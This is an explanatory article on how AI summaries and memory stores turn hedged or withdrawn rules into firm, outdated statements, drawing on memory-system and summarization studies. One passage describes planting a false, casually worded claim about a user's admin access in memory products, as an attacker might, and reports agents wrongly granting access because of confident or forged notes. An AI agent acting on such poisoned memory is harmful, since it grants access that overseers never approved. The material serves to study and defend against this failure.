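# Faithfulness of AI summaries of evolving rules and amendments

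## What a summary of a changing rule has to keep

Summarizing a changing rule means reading the rule and everything its author has since said about it, then writing a short update that tells other people what the rule is now. The person or body with the right to set and change the rule is called the principal, and may be a competition organiser, a manager, a legislature or someone giving instructions to an AI system. After announcing a rule, principals usually answer questions, think aloud, add exceptions and take things back, often in the same channel and the same tone. Most readers see only the update, so in practice they follow the version of the rule written there.

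AI systems now write many such updates, from meeting notes to the running commentary on prediction markets. These systems usually rely on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage and can therefore also answer questions and condense documents. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an AI agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The agent runs a search or edits a file, reads the result, decides what to do next and carries on, sometimes for hours.

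Long jobs produce more text than a model can take in at once. One solution is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary that Claude writes. The agent then works from the summary, though developers can also keep the latest turns word for word. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. If the default summary drops something a later turn needs, developers can write their own summarizing instructions.

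A memory system does a similar job when it rewrites what people said into short notes, stores them, and gives them to the model in later conversations. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, calls it "a compressor with a database attached". Designers tune these systems for length, speed and ease of retrieval, and Kwon points out that all three aims favor dropping words that aren't part of the answer. Those words include hedges, attributions and dates, which a summary of a changing rule has to keep.

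### One week of remarks

In a hypothetical design competition, the organiser sets a rule with two parts: teams have up to four members, and entries close at midnight on Friday. During the week, the organiser posts four remarks.

- Monday: "I'm leaning towards allowing a fifth member for design, let me think."
- Tuesday: "Entries must be in by 18:00."
- Wednesday: "Scrap the 18:00 thing, midnight stands."
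- Thursday: "Probably no late entries, unless the site goes down."

Someone who opens the channel on Friday morning wants to know how large a team may be, when the deadline is and what happens to a late upload. Picking out these topics is easy, but the answers depend on six properties of the remarks besides their topic.

A statement's standing is how settled it is and whose word it rests on. It can be decided, tentative, hearsay or disputed. Monday's remark is tentative. "Leaning towards" is a hedge, wording that lowers the speaker's commitment, and "let me think" shows that the organiser hasn't decided yet. Kwon proposes that memory systems use separate fields for the claim, its source, its certainty (asserted, hedged, rumour or unverified) and the date when it held.

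A rule's force is whether it obliges, forbids, permits or only recommends, and "entries must be in" obliges. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines words for these levels in internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement and MAY marks something truly optional. SHOULD means there may be valid reasons to do otherwise, but only after weighing the consequences. Bradner adds that the requirement level of the surrounding document modifies the force of these words. Context matters in chat too, where a "must" from someone thinking aloud doesn't oblige anyone.

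A summary also has to keep a statement's status, which is whether it is in force, replaced, withdrawn or not yet in effect. Status is separate from standing. On Tuesday the organiser firmly meant 18:00, so the remark's standing was decided, but it was withdrawn a day later. Lawyers have long had to be careful about status. The *Glossary* of Legislation.gov.uk, the official website of UK law, defines an end date for each version of a provision as the day on which a new version succeeds it or it otherwise ceases to have effect. A provision that has not yet come into force is "prospective".

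A condition is a circumstance on which a statement depends. Thursday's condition is explicit ("unless the site goes down"). Monday's remark has a less obvious one, since the fifth member would be there "for design".

The source is whoever made the statement. All four remarks come from the organiser, which makes this thread simpler than most. If a competitor had posted "fifth members are fine now", the post would have looked just like an announcement, but the rule would have stayed the same because competitors have no right to change it.

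A summary has to keep the order of the remarks, because Wednesday's makes sense only as an answer to Tuesday's. It also has to keep the date of each remark separate from the date it applies to, since the two can differ. The *Glossary* makes the same distinction between the date a minister or other authority makes an instrument and the date it comes into force. The organiser set the 18:00 deadline on Tuesday, for Friday. Tuesday's remark doesn't mention Friday, so the reader has to get that date from the rule that the remark amends.

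Stance preservation is the name for keeping standing, force, status, conditions and source intact while making a text shorter.

### The correct state and a faulty digest

On Friday morning the rules are as follows.

| Subject | In force | Still open | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Up to four members | The organiser is considering a fifth member for design | Nothing |
| Deadline | Midnight on Friday | Nothing | 18:00, which the organiser set on Tuesday and scrapped on Wednesday |
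| Late entries | Nothing beyond the deadline itself | Probably none, with a possible exception if the site goes down | Nothing |

The rules in force are the same after the four remarks as before them. The organiser has considered one change, made and reversed another, and indicated how a third question will probably be decided. In the last row, "Probably no late entries, unless the site goes down" means that late work might be accepted after a crash, not that it will be, and a good update would keep that uncertainty.

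Now suppose an AI system condenses the week into this digest: "Teams may have up to five members. Entries must be in by 18:00 on Friday. No late entries." The digest is short and clear, but all three statements are wrong.

The first line presents Monday's thought as a decision. This is hardening, which means presenting a tentative or conditional statement as settled or unconditional. The digest also omits "for design", so five programmers would think they were eligible. Any team that signs up with five people breaks the current rule.

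The 18:00 deadline is a stale rule, a withdrawn or replaced statement that a summary still presents as in force. The digest leaves out Wednesday's remark, which was a reversal (a later remark in which the principal withdraws, corrects or replaces an earlier one). A team that finishes at 20:00 may therefore not submit, although it has four hours left.

"No late entries" is another case of hardening, because it omits both the hedge and the condition. If the site fails at ten to midnight, a team that relies on the digest has no reason to think writing to the organiser is worthwhile.

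The faulty digest has eighteen words, but repeating the original rule unchanged takes only twelve: "Teams have up to four members. Entries close at midnight on Friday." Brevity therefore doesn't explain the digest's errors. The shorter version leaves out the open questions, which some readers would want, but nobody would break a rule by following it.

### Two rates

With many threads and many digests, one can count. The hardening rate is the share of tentative remarks kept in a summary that it presents as settled:

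hardening rate = tentative remarks presented as settled ÷ tentative remarks kept in the summary

The organiser made two tentative remarks, on Monday and on Thursday. The faulty digest presents both as settled, so its hardening rate is 2 of 2, or 100%.

The stale-rule rate is the share of withdrawn remarks that a summary presents as in force:

stale-rule rate = withdrawn remarks presented as in force ÷ all withdrawn remarks

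The organiser withdrew one remark, the 18:00 deadline, and the digest presents it as in force. That is 1 of 1, again 100%. (Counts this small only show the arithmetic. A rate that means something needs a good many threads.)

The hardening rate and the stale-rule rate have different denominators, and the hardening rate excludes remarks that the summary leaves out. The twelve-word digest keeps neither tentative remark, so it has no hardening rate, while its stale-rule rate is 0 of 1. A result in Kwon shows how much the choice of denominator can matter. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to summarize eight notes in 25 words total, it handled claims whose uncertainty was in brackets in three ways: it kept the uncertainty 21% of the time, stated the claim as bare fact 28% of the time and dropped the claim 52% of the time (the figures are rounded). The share that hardened was 28% of all the claims, but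 about 57% of the claims that survived, which are the ones the hardening rate counts. The second figure matters to readers because they see only the surviving claims, but it should always be reported with the share that was dropped. Otherwise a system could improve its score by leaving out the remarks it would have hardened.

The nearest published counterpart is the laundering rate in *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), which measures how often a memory store rewrites a planted, hedged claim as a confident fact. Such errors can be severe. In a test of the memory product mem0 in *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), the input was "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg." The stored note stated Alice's promotion as a fact and gave it an approximate date that was not in the input.

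The stale-rule rate should count only withdrawals that the summarizing system was shown. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon tested two memory products on conversations about Alice, an administrator who later lost the role. Both products updated their notes when the conversation included the loss. When it happened elsewhere, both kept the old role in all four test conversations, with no sign that it might be out of date. Outdated notes do the reader the same harm whether or not the system saw the change. But when the system never received it, a better summarizer could have helped only by keeping the date and the hedge.

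### Omission and softening

A summary can also fail by omission, leaving out something the reader needs to understand or follow the rule. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) lists the usual losses as a decision, a qualification, a numerical detail or a condition, and notes that the source can fully support a summary with such a gap. Omissions are hard to catch because they leave no words in the summary to inspect.

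A summary has to leave things out, so not every gap is an error. Whether the twelve-word digest should have mentioned the possible fifth member depends on who reads it. A team of four with a designer waiting would want to know. Judgements of this kind vary a lot unless someone writes down a standard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two leading AI models grade the importance of the same details from medical consultations. The models' agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a different set of details, so the comparison is not clean, but the difference is large.

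Omission was more common than hardening in the same study, which covered only one field. Fox and colleagues checked 53 clinicians' notes against transcripts of the consultations and found 1,030 discrepancies. Missing facts made up 56% of them. Outright errors came next, followed by what the study calls hardened uncertainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. Clinicians wrote these notes themselves, so hardening is not unique to machines.

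Softening is the opposite error, in which the summary makes a firm rule sound optional. "Teams should aim to submit by midnight on Friday" weakens a deadline from MUST to SHOULD, in Bradner's terms, and a team that relies on it might submit at one in the morning and miss the deadline. A summary can also make a claim sound less certain than it was. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, count it as a failure when a source has "confirmed" and the summary has "claims" or "alleges". They accept a summary only if it keeps the claim unmodified and at full strength, though the summarizer may add an explicit disclaimer separate from the claim. That seems the right standard for rules too. A digest may note that the organiser's wording is unclear, but it should not blur the wording itself.

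Zahraei and colleagues worked with claims that models have learned to reject, such as health misinformation. On subjects where the models had not learned a firm position, nearly all the summaries were faithful when the prompt simply asked for a summary. A competition deadline is one of those subjects, so these results give little reason to expect softening there. Softening is still worth counting because the hardening rate alone can be misleading. A system that put "probably" in front of every line would never harden anything, but its readers would have no idea when to submit.

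### Why support from the source is not enough

The usual standard for a summary is faithfulness. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) states the definition that most benchmarks assume: a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it. Each sentence scores 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not, and the summary's score is the lowest of these, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0.

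People who label summaries do not seem to consistently apply the rule that a summary is only as faithful as its worst sentence. A summary with one bad sentence in three averages 0.67, and annotators often pass it on overall impression. The study compared human labels on four benchmarks with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five AI judges. On two benchmarks, the average of the verdicts matched the human labels better than the minimum did for all five judges. On the other two, it did so for three of the five. Averaging is a poor way to score summaries of rules, because a digest that gets the team size and lateness policy right but the deadline wrong is less useful than a score of 0.67 suggests.

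"Supports" also needs a definition, and *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a logical one. The source D supports a summary sentence s if s follows from D (D ⊨ s), and s contradicts the source if its negation follows (D ⊨ ¬s). If neither follows, and outside knowledge does not support s either, s is fabricated. By this scheme, about 6% of summary sentences were unfaithful even for leading 2025 models such as GPT-5.

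With the organiser's rule and four remarks as D, the faulty digest's claim that "Teams may have up to five members" fails that test if the checker is strict, because "I'm leaning towards" doesn't establish permission. A checker that only looks for the claim will find a fifth member mentioned on Monday and let it through. Kwon argues in *FACTWASH* that automatic factuality metrics let through claims that have kept their content but lost their hedge. Older error lists for dialogue summaries cover part of this problem. *CONFIT* (2021) has a category for getting words like "may", "should" and "could" wrong, and *TofuEval* (2024) has one for errors of tense, aspect and modality. Hardening is therefore a breach of faithfulness on a strict reading, but faithfulness is often read loosely.

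The 18:00 line is harder to judge. The organiser wrote exactly "Entries must be in by 18:00", but D also contains the withdrawal of that rule. If we treat the thread as an unordered set of statements, it contradicts itself, and logic alone cannot settle which statement holds. We also need the dates and the knowledge that a principal's later word overrides the earlier one. Ding and colleagues removed self-contradictory documents before labelling, which is sensible for the passages they used. But a week of ordinary rule-making looks a lot like a self-contradictory document, so a benchmark that filters those out will be of little use for testing how summaries handle stale rules.

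Copying the principal's exact words doesn't guarantee a faithful summary either. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) studied 1,600 summaries made entirely of text copied from the source, which 16 systems had produced from 100 news articles. Human annotators found at least one of five kinds of problem in 30.3% of them. One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, and that an Indian army team planned a clean-up because climbers leave their rubbish behind. The summary left out the sentences about rubbish, so the clean-up appeared to be a response to the failed climbs.

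Only two of the five kinds of error, affecting 3.9% and 1.1% of the summaries, involve a statement that does not follow from the source. At least a quarter of all the summaries therefore had a problem that would be missed by checking whether the source supports each statement. These were older systems, some of which cut sentences into fragments, so the figure should not be applied to current models. The way the errors arise is still relevant, because "No late entries" is also a fragment, cut off just before its condition.

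A summary can follow logically from its source and still mislead. The sentence "On Tuesday the organiser said that entries must be in by 18:00" is supported by the thread and will stay true whatever anyone says later, but anyone who reads it without Wednesday's remark will get the deadline wrong.

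## How tentative remarks become firm statements

The faulty digest turned "I'm leaning towards allowing a fifth member for design, let me think" into "Teams may have up to five members." A model can make this change without misreading the organiser. An instruction to write short, self-contained facts may be enough to cause it, and memory systems rely on such instructions. The default instruction that Kwon used in *Manufactured Confidence* is to write "short standalone statements (one per line) that a later agent can rely on".

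### From a remark to a stored note

Kwon opens *FACTWASH* with an example. An agent is told that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the note saved in its memory reads "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026."

The note is three words longer than the remark, so brevity didn't cause the problem here, just as it didn't in the faulty digest. The rewrite makes the sentence stand alone. It replaces "this morning" with a calendar date, because nobody reading the note in October could tell which morning was meant. It adds a role, because "promoted" is vague without one. "Someone said" can't be made specific in the same way, because the remark doesn't name the speaker. The sentence is complete without those words, and it still answers the question a later reader will probably ask, which is what role Alice has.

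Qualifiers such as "probably", "I think", "last week" or "unless the site goes down" are easy to drop because the sentence is still grammatical without them, and nothing in it shows that words are missing. Adding an exact date makes the problem worse, because it makes a rumour look like an official record.

The hedge may be in a separate sentence from the claim, as in Kwon's example, "Alice has admin. Not sure though." The first sentence looks like a fact worth storing, but the second doesn't when read on its own.

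In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon also checked whether the hedge is lost when the language model rewrites a remark or later, when the system searches its notes. Many memory systems search with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Kwon compared several sentences with "Alice's clearance is admin" on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. A plain rewording scored 0.90 and a version with "probably" scored 0.91, so a search would treat the two as equally good matches. But a simple classifier could perfectly separate hedged from confident sentences using the same embeddings. The index therefore preserves the hedge if the system stores the hedged sentence, and the loss happens when the language model rewrites the remark.

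### What memory products keep

Kwon tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to turn conversations into standalone facts. Each received the same false claim about Alice in five casual phrasings, as an attacker might plant it. Both products turned all five remarks into plain, unattributed statements. A third store, included for comparison, kept every turn word for word and did this with none of them. In one remark, the claim that Alice "made admin last Friday" came between a mention of a broken coffee machine and "anyway talk soon". mem0 stored it as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

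The score of five out of five, against zero for the verbatim store, measures something narrower than hardening. Kwon describes the five remarks as hedged, but none contains a real hedge. "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" is casual without being tentative, and another begins "Just confirming". The laundering rate also counts a note as laundered if it asserts the claim without a sign of attribution, such as "said" or "user:". The verbatim store puts "user:" in front of every turn, so it scores zero almost by design. The test does show that both products remove the speaker and the offhand setting, but this depends on the model doing the extraction. When Kwon ran mem0 with GPT-4o mini, three of the five notes kept an attribution such as "a user noted".

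A smaller test by Kwon did use real hedges. It tried three kinds of wording, with twelve subjects each, on Zep, a memory product that stores facts as dated links between people and things. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" in 11 of 12 cases, and it dropped the attribution from claims attributed to somebody in all 12. Zep also keeps the original message, so a careful reader could still find the doubt alongside the flat version. If other products behave the same way, the "probably" in an organiser's remark is more likely to be kept than the "I heard" in a competitor's "I heard that fifth members are fine", even though the competitor's remark needs its label more.

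mem0 had trouble with hearsay too. For *FACTWASH*, Kwon gave an unmodified copy of mem0 2.0.7 ten remarks of hedged hearsay. It stored nothing for two of them, and an automatic checker flagged 5 of the 8 notes it wrote for the rest. With so few notes, the 95% interval runs from 31% to 86%. The checker is fallible as well, and wrongly flagged one of five notes from confidently worded remarks. Results also change from run to run. The rumour about Alice and the reorg, which mem0 turned into a dated fact in this test, produced no note at all on another occasion.

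### How common the loss is

*FACTWASH* reports that 11 of the 20 bad notes (55%) in its conversational hearsay set had lost a hedge, an attribution, a negation or a limit on scope. In its business email set, 2 of the 29 bad notes (7%) had. These percentages are shares of the bad notes only, not of everything a memory system writes. The rest were bad for other reasons, mostly because the model had invented or inferred something.

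The email figure comes from the Enron archive, a public collection of a failed energy company's emails. A model extracted 1,415 candidate notes from threads with quoted or forwarded content. Kwon labelled 101 of them without seeing the checker's verdicts, and 94 of the labels were usable. Of those 94 notes, 2 (about 2%) had lost standing or scope. This is only a rough estimate for all 1,415 notes, because flagged notes were overrepresented in the sample.

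The 55% can't be taken as a comparable rate for ordinary conversation, because Kwon built those conversations to contain hearsay and treats the figure as an upper bound for that setting. Kwon was also the only labeller, and gave the same label 70% of the time when relabelling 40 of the email notes. The gap between the two sets is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005), but the sets differ in subject and in how Kwon sampled and labelled them. It seems safe to conclude that the loss is more common where people pass on hearsay, but not how many times more common.

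The email result may also be too reassuring when applied to rules. One bad note read "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", when the email had only asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report. Kwon reasonably classes this as a false claim rather than a lost hedge, since no hedge was dropped. But a question is about as tentative as a remark can be. If "Could we allow a fifth member?" became "Teams can have five members", competitors would be misled just as badly as by the first line of the faulty digest.

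### Conditions that blur

A condition can go missing like a hedge, but the result isn't always a firmer statement. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the memory systems Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem. In one task, a system reads a short essay about a character who does something only under a certain condition, such as drawing elaborate maps only after a negotiation. A model then uses the stored notes to decide whether the character would do it in a given situation. The task has 100 essays that state the whole rule in one sentence and 100 harder ones that spread it over three.

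On the harder essays, all four systems compressed too much, either changing the original message or removing details that the answer depended on. One character, Thorne, builds miniature clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The notes mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart on the workshop wall but not the threshold. When the question put Thorne's motivation at 5 out of 10, the model answered "Probably not a full new build right now", but the correct answer was no. In another case, a character who watched birds only on the kitchen windowsill became one who was "usually" or "often" drawn there.

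Here a strict limit became a tendency, which is closer to softening than to hardening. The same process might turn a team-size limit into "teams usually have up to four members". Some of the vagueness may have come from the essays, though. The instructions for the harder essays forbade phrases like "only when" and asked for looser links such as "it's usually in those moods", so a system that stored "usually" could have been copying what it read.

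When Garg and colleagues replaced the model inside the systems with stronger ones, results improved little and sometimes got worse. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, so the test doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Storing conversations word for word worked best on these conditional rules. It did worse when an answer depended on several facts from different conversations, because the system had to find all of them and nothing in the store connected them.

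### Spoken hedges

People who make rules in a chat channel hedge informally, and informal hedges seem to be the easiest to lose. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used a small model, Qwen2 7B, to summarize the transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos, and counted hedges per word before and after.

Conversational hedges such as "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder" became rarer. Formal ones such as "it is considered that" and "in some cases" became more common, but the increase was smaller than the loss. In another condition, where a model picked out the medical sentences and kept their original wording, neither kind of hedge changed significantly. This suggests that the changes came more from rewriting than from selection. The organiser's "I'm leaning towards" and "let me think" are much more like "I wonder"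 than "it is considered that".

Words that express certainty also became rarer in the summaries, while institutional and technical terms took up a larger share of the text. Wake and colleagues suggest that this made the misleading videos seem more coherent and authoritative. A second model then sorted the videos into medically sound and misleading ones. It mistook 1 of the 64 misleading videos for a sound one when it worked from full transcripts, and 32 when it worked from the summaries. The loss of hedges is only one of several possible causes, but the result suggests that counting confident words is an unreliable way to measure hardening, because a summary can sound more official than its source without adding any.

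### Scientific claims that grow

Research papers have something like conditions too. A finding holds for certain patients, at a certain dose, over a certain period. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions that the summaries had broadened by dropping the limits on who or what the finding covered, changing past tense to present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

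One trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group, leaving out the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo. Another paper described its results as supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned this report of evidence into a recommendation, writing that the diet "should be considered".

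Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in summaries as in the original abstracts, but the models differed widely. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, the number was 89 with LLaMA 3.3 70B, 65 with ChatGPT-4o, 46 with DeepSeek and 19 with Claude 2.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because, they report, none of its models differed significantly from the source texts. The evidence is weaker for the newest Claude model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 broad conclusions where the source texts had 20. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064), which does not show that the model matched the source texts.

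Specialist human summarizers did better. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared several models' summaries with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. Human writers with less expertise, such as those in a university press office, might have done worse than these experts.

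Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's rate rose from 46 to 87 in 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training plays a part, because people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, but they didn't test this. *Generics in science communication* found that language models rated general scientific claims higher than both laypeople and experts did, which may also help explain the broad conclusions.

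A summary can broaden a claim without making it sound more certain. Many of the overgeneralized summaries still contained words like "suggests" or "may". For a rule, the nearest equivalent is dropping "for design" from Monday's remark. The resulting summary, "The organiser may allow a fifth member", is still tentative but no longer limited to design.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and there seems to be no direct replication on later ones. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) is the closest study, and it measures certainty directly. Most of the models it tested tended to express more certainty than the source text when paraphrasing. Qwen3 8B, for example, turned a cautious reading of a medical scan into a definite finding. Because a paraphrase doesn't have to be shorter than its source, this is further evidence that pressure to save words is not the only cause. Changing the prompt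 reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

The two studies reached different results on lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and recommend the lower setting. *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that greedy decoding made certainty distortion worse. In greedy decoding the model always picks the most likely next word, which is essentially what happens at temperature 0. Both results could be right, because breadth and certainty are different things, but then a low temperature would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

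### Summaries of summaries

A tentative claim may become firmer before a model summarizes it. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had the model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated their main result in different sections. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion and stronger in the abstract and conclusions, so a system that can read only the abstract starts from a more confident version. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections were about the same. No human checked the ratings, but using a model makes sense because Thelwall wanted to know how a model would read the papers.

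Abstracts may also be becoming less tentative. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The timing is consistent with AI-assisted writing removing hedges, but doesn't prove that it does.

Repeated rewriting can add to the effect. In the medical texts in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, the shifts in certainty accumulated with each paraphrase, while in the scientific texts most of the change came with the first. Either pattern is a problem for a weekly digest that an AI system writes from daily digests. If a daily digest has already turned a tentative remark into "Teams may have up to five members", the weekly digest can repeat the error even when it summarizes its source accurately.

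### How agents respond to the wording

Hardening would do less harm if later readers were suspicious of stored notes. Kwon tested whether AI agents are, using a simple access-control task. The agent receives requests to open resources at four levels: viewer, editor, admin and owner. It can grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it can't reliably tell the person's clearance. Alice is really a viewer, but a note in the prompt lists her as an admin. This stage uses no memory product, so any difference in the results comes from the wording of the note.

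Kwon tried seven wordings on five models, with 72 requests for each combination. The table shows the share of requests that the agent wrongly granted.

| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement that Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, with "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
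| The same, with a forged "system of record" as the source | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Hedged, with "a user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% recurs because of the mix of requests. An agent that believes the note grants access to everything an admin could open and refuses only what needs an owner. When the wording was confident, the source of the claim made almost no difference, except that Haiku granted less when the claim came from a user. An invented official source had about the same effect as a statement with no source. Hedges stopped most of the wrong grants, and all of them on some models. A memory system that removes a hedge therefore removes the words that would have made the agent cautious.

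In a reversed test on three of the models, Alice was an admin, but the note described her as a viewer without hedging. All three refused requests they should have granted, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain the agents' errors. When the note was changed to "probably only a viewer", Sonnet and Llama stopped making this mistake, but GPT-4o mini still refused every time.

In a second task, the agent approved expenses against an inflated budget figure. The source again made no difference, as plain, attributed and forged figures all led to wrong approvals 38% of the time on every model. But "probably" helped much less than it had in the access task. It cut Haiku's wrong approvals to 5%, but Sonnet's only fell to 33%, and those of GPT-4o mini and Qwen didn't fall at all. Keeping a hedge in the note can therefore make an agent more careful, but it doesn't always do so.

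Agents discounted hearsay less than any other hedge. Kwon grouped several phrasings by type and averaged the rate of wrong grants for each model. Words like "probably" and "might" led to wrong grants at most 13% of the time, compared with 27% to 54% for hearsay. On four of the five models, "Alice is reportedly an admin" had the same effect as a plain statement. The rate for hearsay fell to 5% with GPT-5.4, a newer model, but was still 41% with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

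The agents' explanations differed more than their decisions. GPT-4o mini and Llama never addressed the word "reportedly" in the 19 grants that Kwon examined for each. Sonnet pointed out the weak evidence in 18 of 19 and granted the request anyway. Zep nearly always removed the hearsay marker, and where it survives, many agents act as if it weren't there.

In the tests with notes from mem0, labeling doubtful notes as "unverified" reduced wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. In another test, the label changed nothing for GPT-4o mini or Qwen. When the note was correct, the label led Haiku to escalate 74% of the requests it should have decided. A much stronger instruction not to trust the note stopped every wrong grant, but only because the agent then escalated everything, including requests it could have decided correctly.

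Kwon's explanation is that a label leaves the confident sentence next to it unchanged, while "probably" changes the claim itself. That fits most of the results, but "recorded but never verified" is nearly a label too, and it stopped almost every wrong grant in the table. Small differences in phrasing seem to matter a great deal, so anyone who relies on a label should test its exact wording on the model that will read it.

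Giving the models a second source worked better. Kwon gave three of them a staff directory that listed Alice's real clearance and told them to check the note against it. They decided every request correctly and escalated none. They went by the directory even without a warning about the note. The directory was always right in this test, but real directories sometimes aren't. For the design competition, the equivalent would be a link from the digest to the organiser's own posts, so that a team about to sign up a fifth member can check them.

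All of these scenarios are artificial, and the percentages describe the tests rather than the error rate of any deployed system. But the problem can arise without a false claim or an attacker. A remark may be true when someone makes it and become false later. Kwon's agents also granted access because of a role that Alice had held but then lost.

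## How withdrawals and corrections get lost

On Wednesday the organiser wrote "Scrap the 18:00 thing, midnight stands", but the faulty digest still gave 18:00 as the deadline. The digest alone doesn't show why. Perhaps the system never received Wednesday's message, or received it and left it out. It may also have put the message next to Tuesday's without connecting the two, or used it to cancel the wrong rule. Any of these failures can leave an outdated rule in the digest, but each needs a different fix.

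### The reversal never arrives

Suppose the organiser announces the 18:00 deadline in the competition's channel, then takes it back in a voice call by saying, "Forget about 18:00, by the way." A system that reads only the channel has no access to the withdrawal.

Kwon's conversations about Alice, who lost the admin role, show how this can affect an agent's decisions. Both mem0 and LangMem updated their notes only when the conversation included the loss. Kwon then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use those notes to decide four access requests per conversation, with four conversations per condition.

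With the updated notes, the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the revocation happened elsewhere, it wrongly granted 11 of 16 with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with LangMem's. As in Kwon's other tests, these rates depend on the mix of requests, but the increase from zero is large, and the only thing that changed was whether the product received the correction.

To prevent this failure, someone has to send the withdrawal somewhere the system will read it, or the system has to check the principal's current rules before anyone relies on its notes. *Supersede* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now run background processes that rewrite a user's stored memories to keep them current. These processes can't correct a rule if the withdrawal is in a conversation they never receive.

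### The system reads the reversal and leaves it out

The organiser might bury the withdrawal in a chatty message: "Great logo drafts, everyone! Judging will take about a week. Oh, and scrap the 18:00 thing." A digest could easily keep the praise and the judging time but omit the last sentence. "The 18:00 thing" means little without Tuesday's message, so a system that extracts self-contained facts may store nothing from it.

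*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) looks for where memory systems lose information by recording each operation that creates, changes or retrieves a note. It collected 1,514 wrong answers from four types of memory system, and human annotators traced 160 failures to the first operation that caused them. The paper also introduces an automatic tracer, and GPT-5.4 turned the tracer's findings into a report on each of two systems.

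The report on Mem0 describes several omissions that could affect withdrawals. The step that extracts facts sometimes returned nothing for a message containing a negative preference or a short judgement. Its instructions also limited it to facts from the user's messages, so it dropped a list of music venues that the assistant had given. A withdrawal could disappear in the same way if an assistant asks "Shall I drop the 18:00 deadline?" and the organiser answers "Yes", because the organiser's message contains almost nothing to extract.

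A system can also store a correction but fail to retrieve it. When one user's count of bird species rose from 27 to 32, Mem0 stored the new total, but its search returned the old one. Another system, EverMemOS, had similar trouble with schedules and bookings, because its ranking step favoured older notes on the same topic over the latest update.

These cases illustrate how withdrawals get lost, but not how often, because the error categories in *MemTrace* don't separate withdrawals from other lost facts. The tracer also makes mistakes. With GPT-5.4, it identified the right type of error in 70% of the Mem0 failures and the exact faulty operation in 59%.

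### Old and new rules side by side

A digest might read, "Entries must be in by 18:00. Midnight stands." It includes both messages but doesn't show that the second cancels the first, so a reader has to guess which deadline applies.

Many memory systems mark a replaced fact as invalid instead of deleting it, so that someone can later check which facts the system treated as current at a given time. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether systems add these marks and whether the marks help. In eight scenarios, an organisation's revoked policy allows something that its replacement forbids, such as releasing software after a single review. A ninth uses a stored command instead of a policy.

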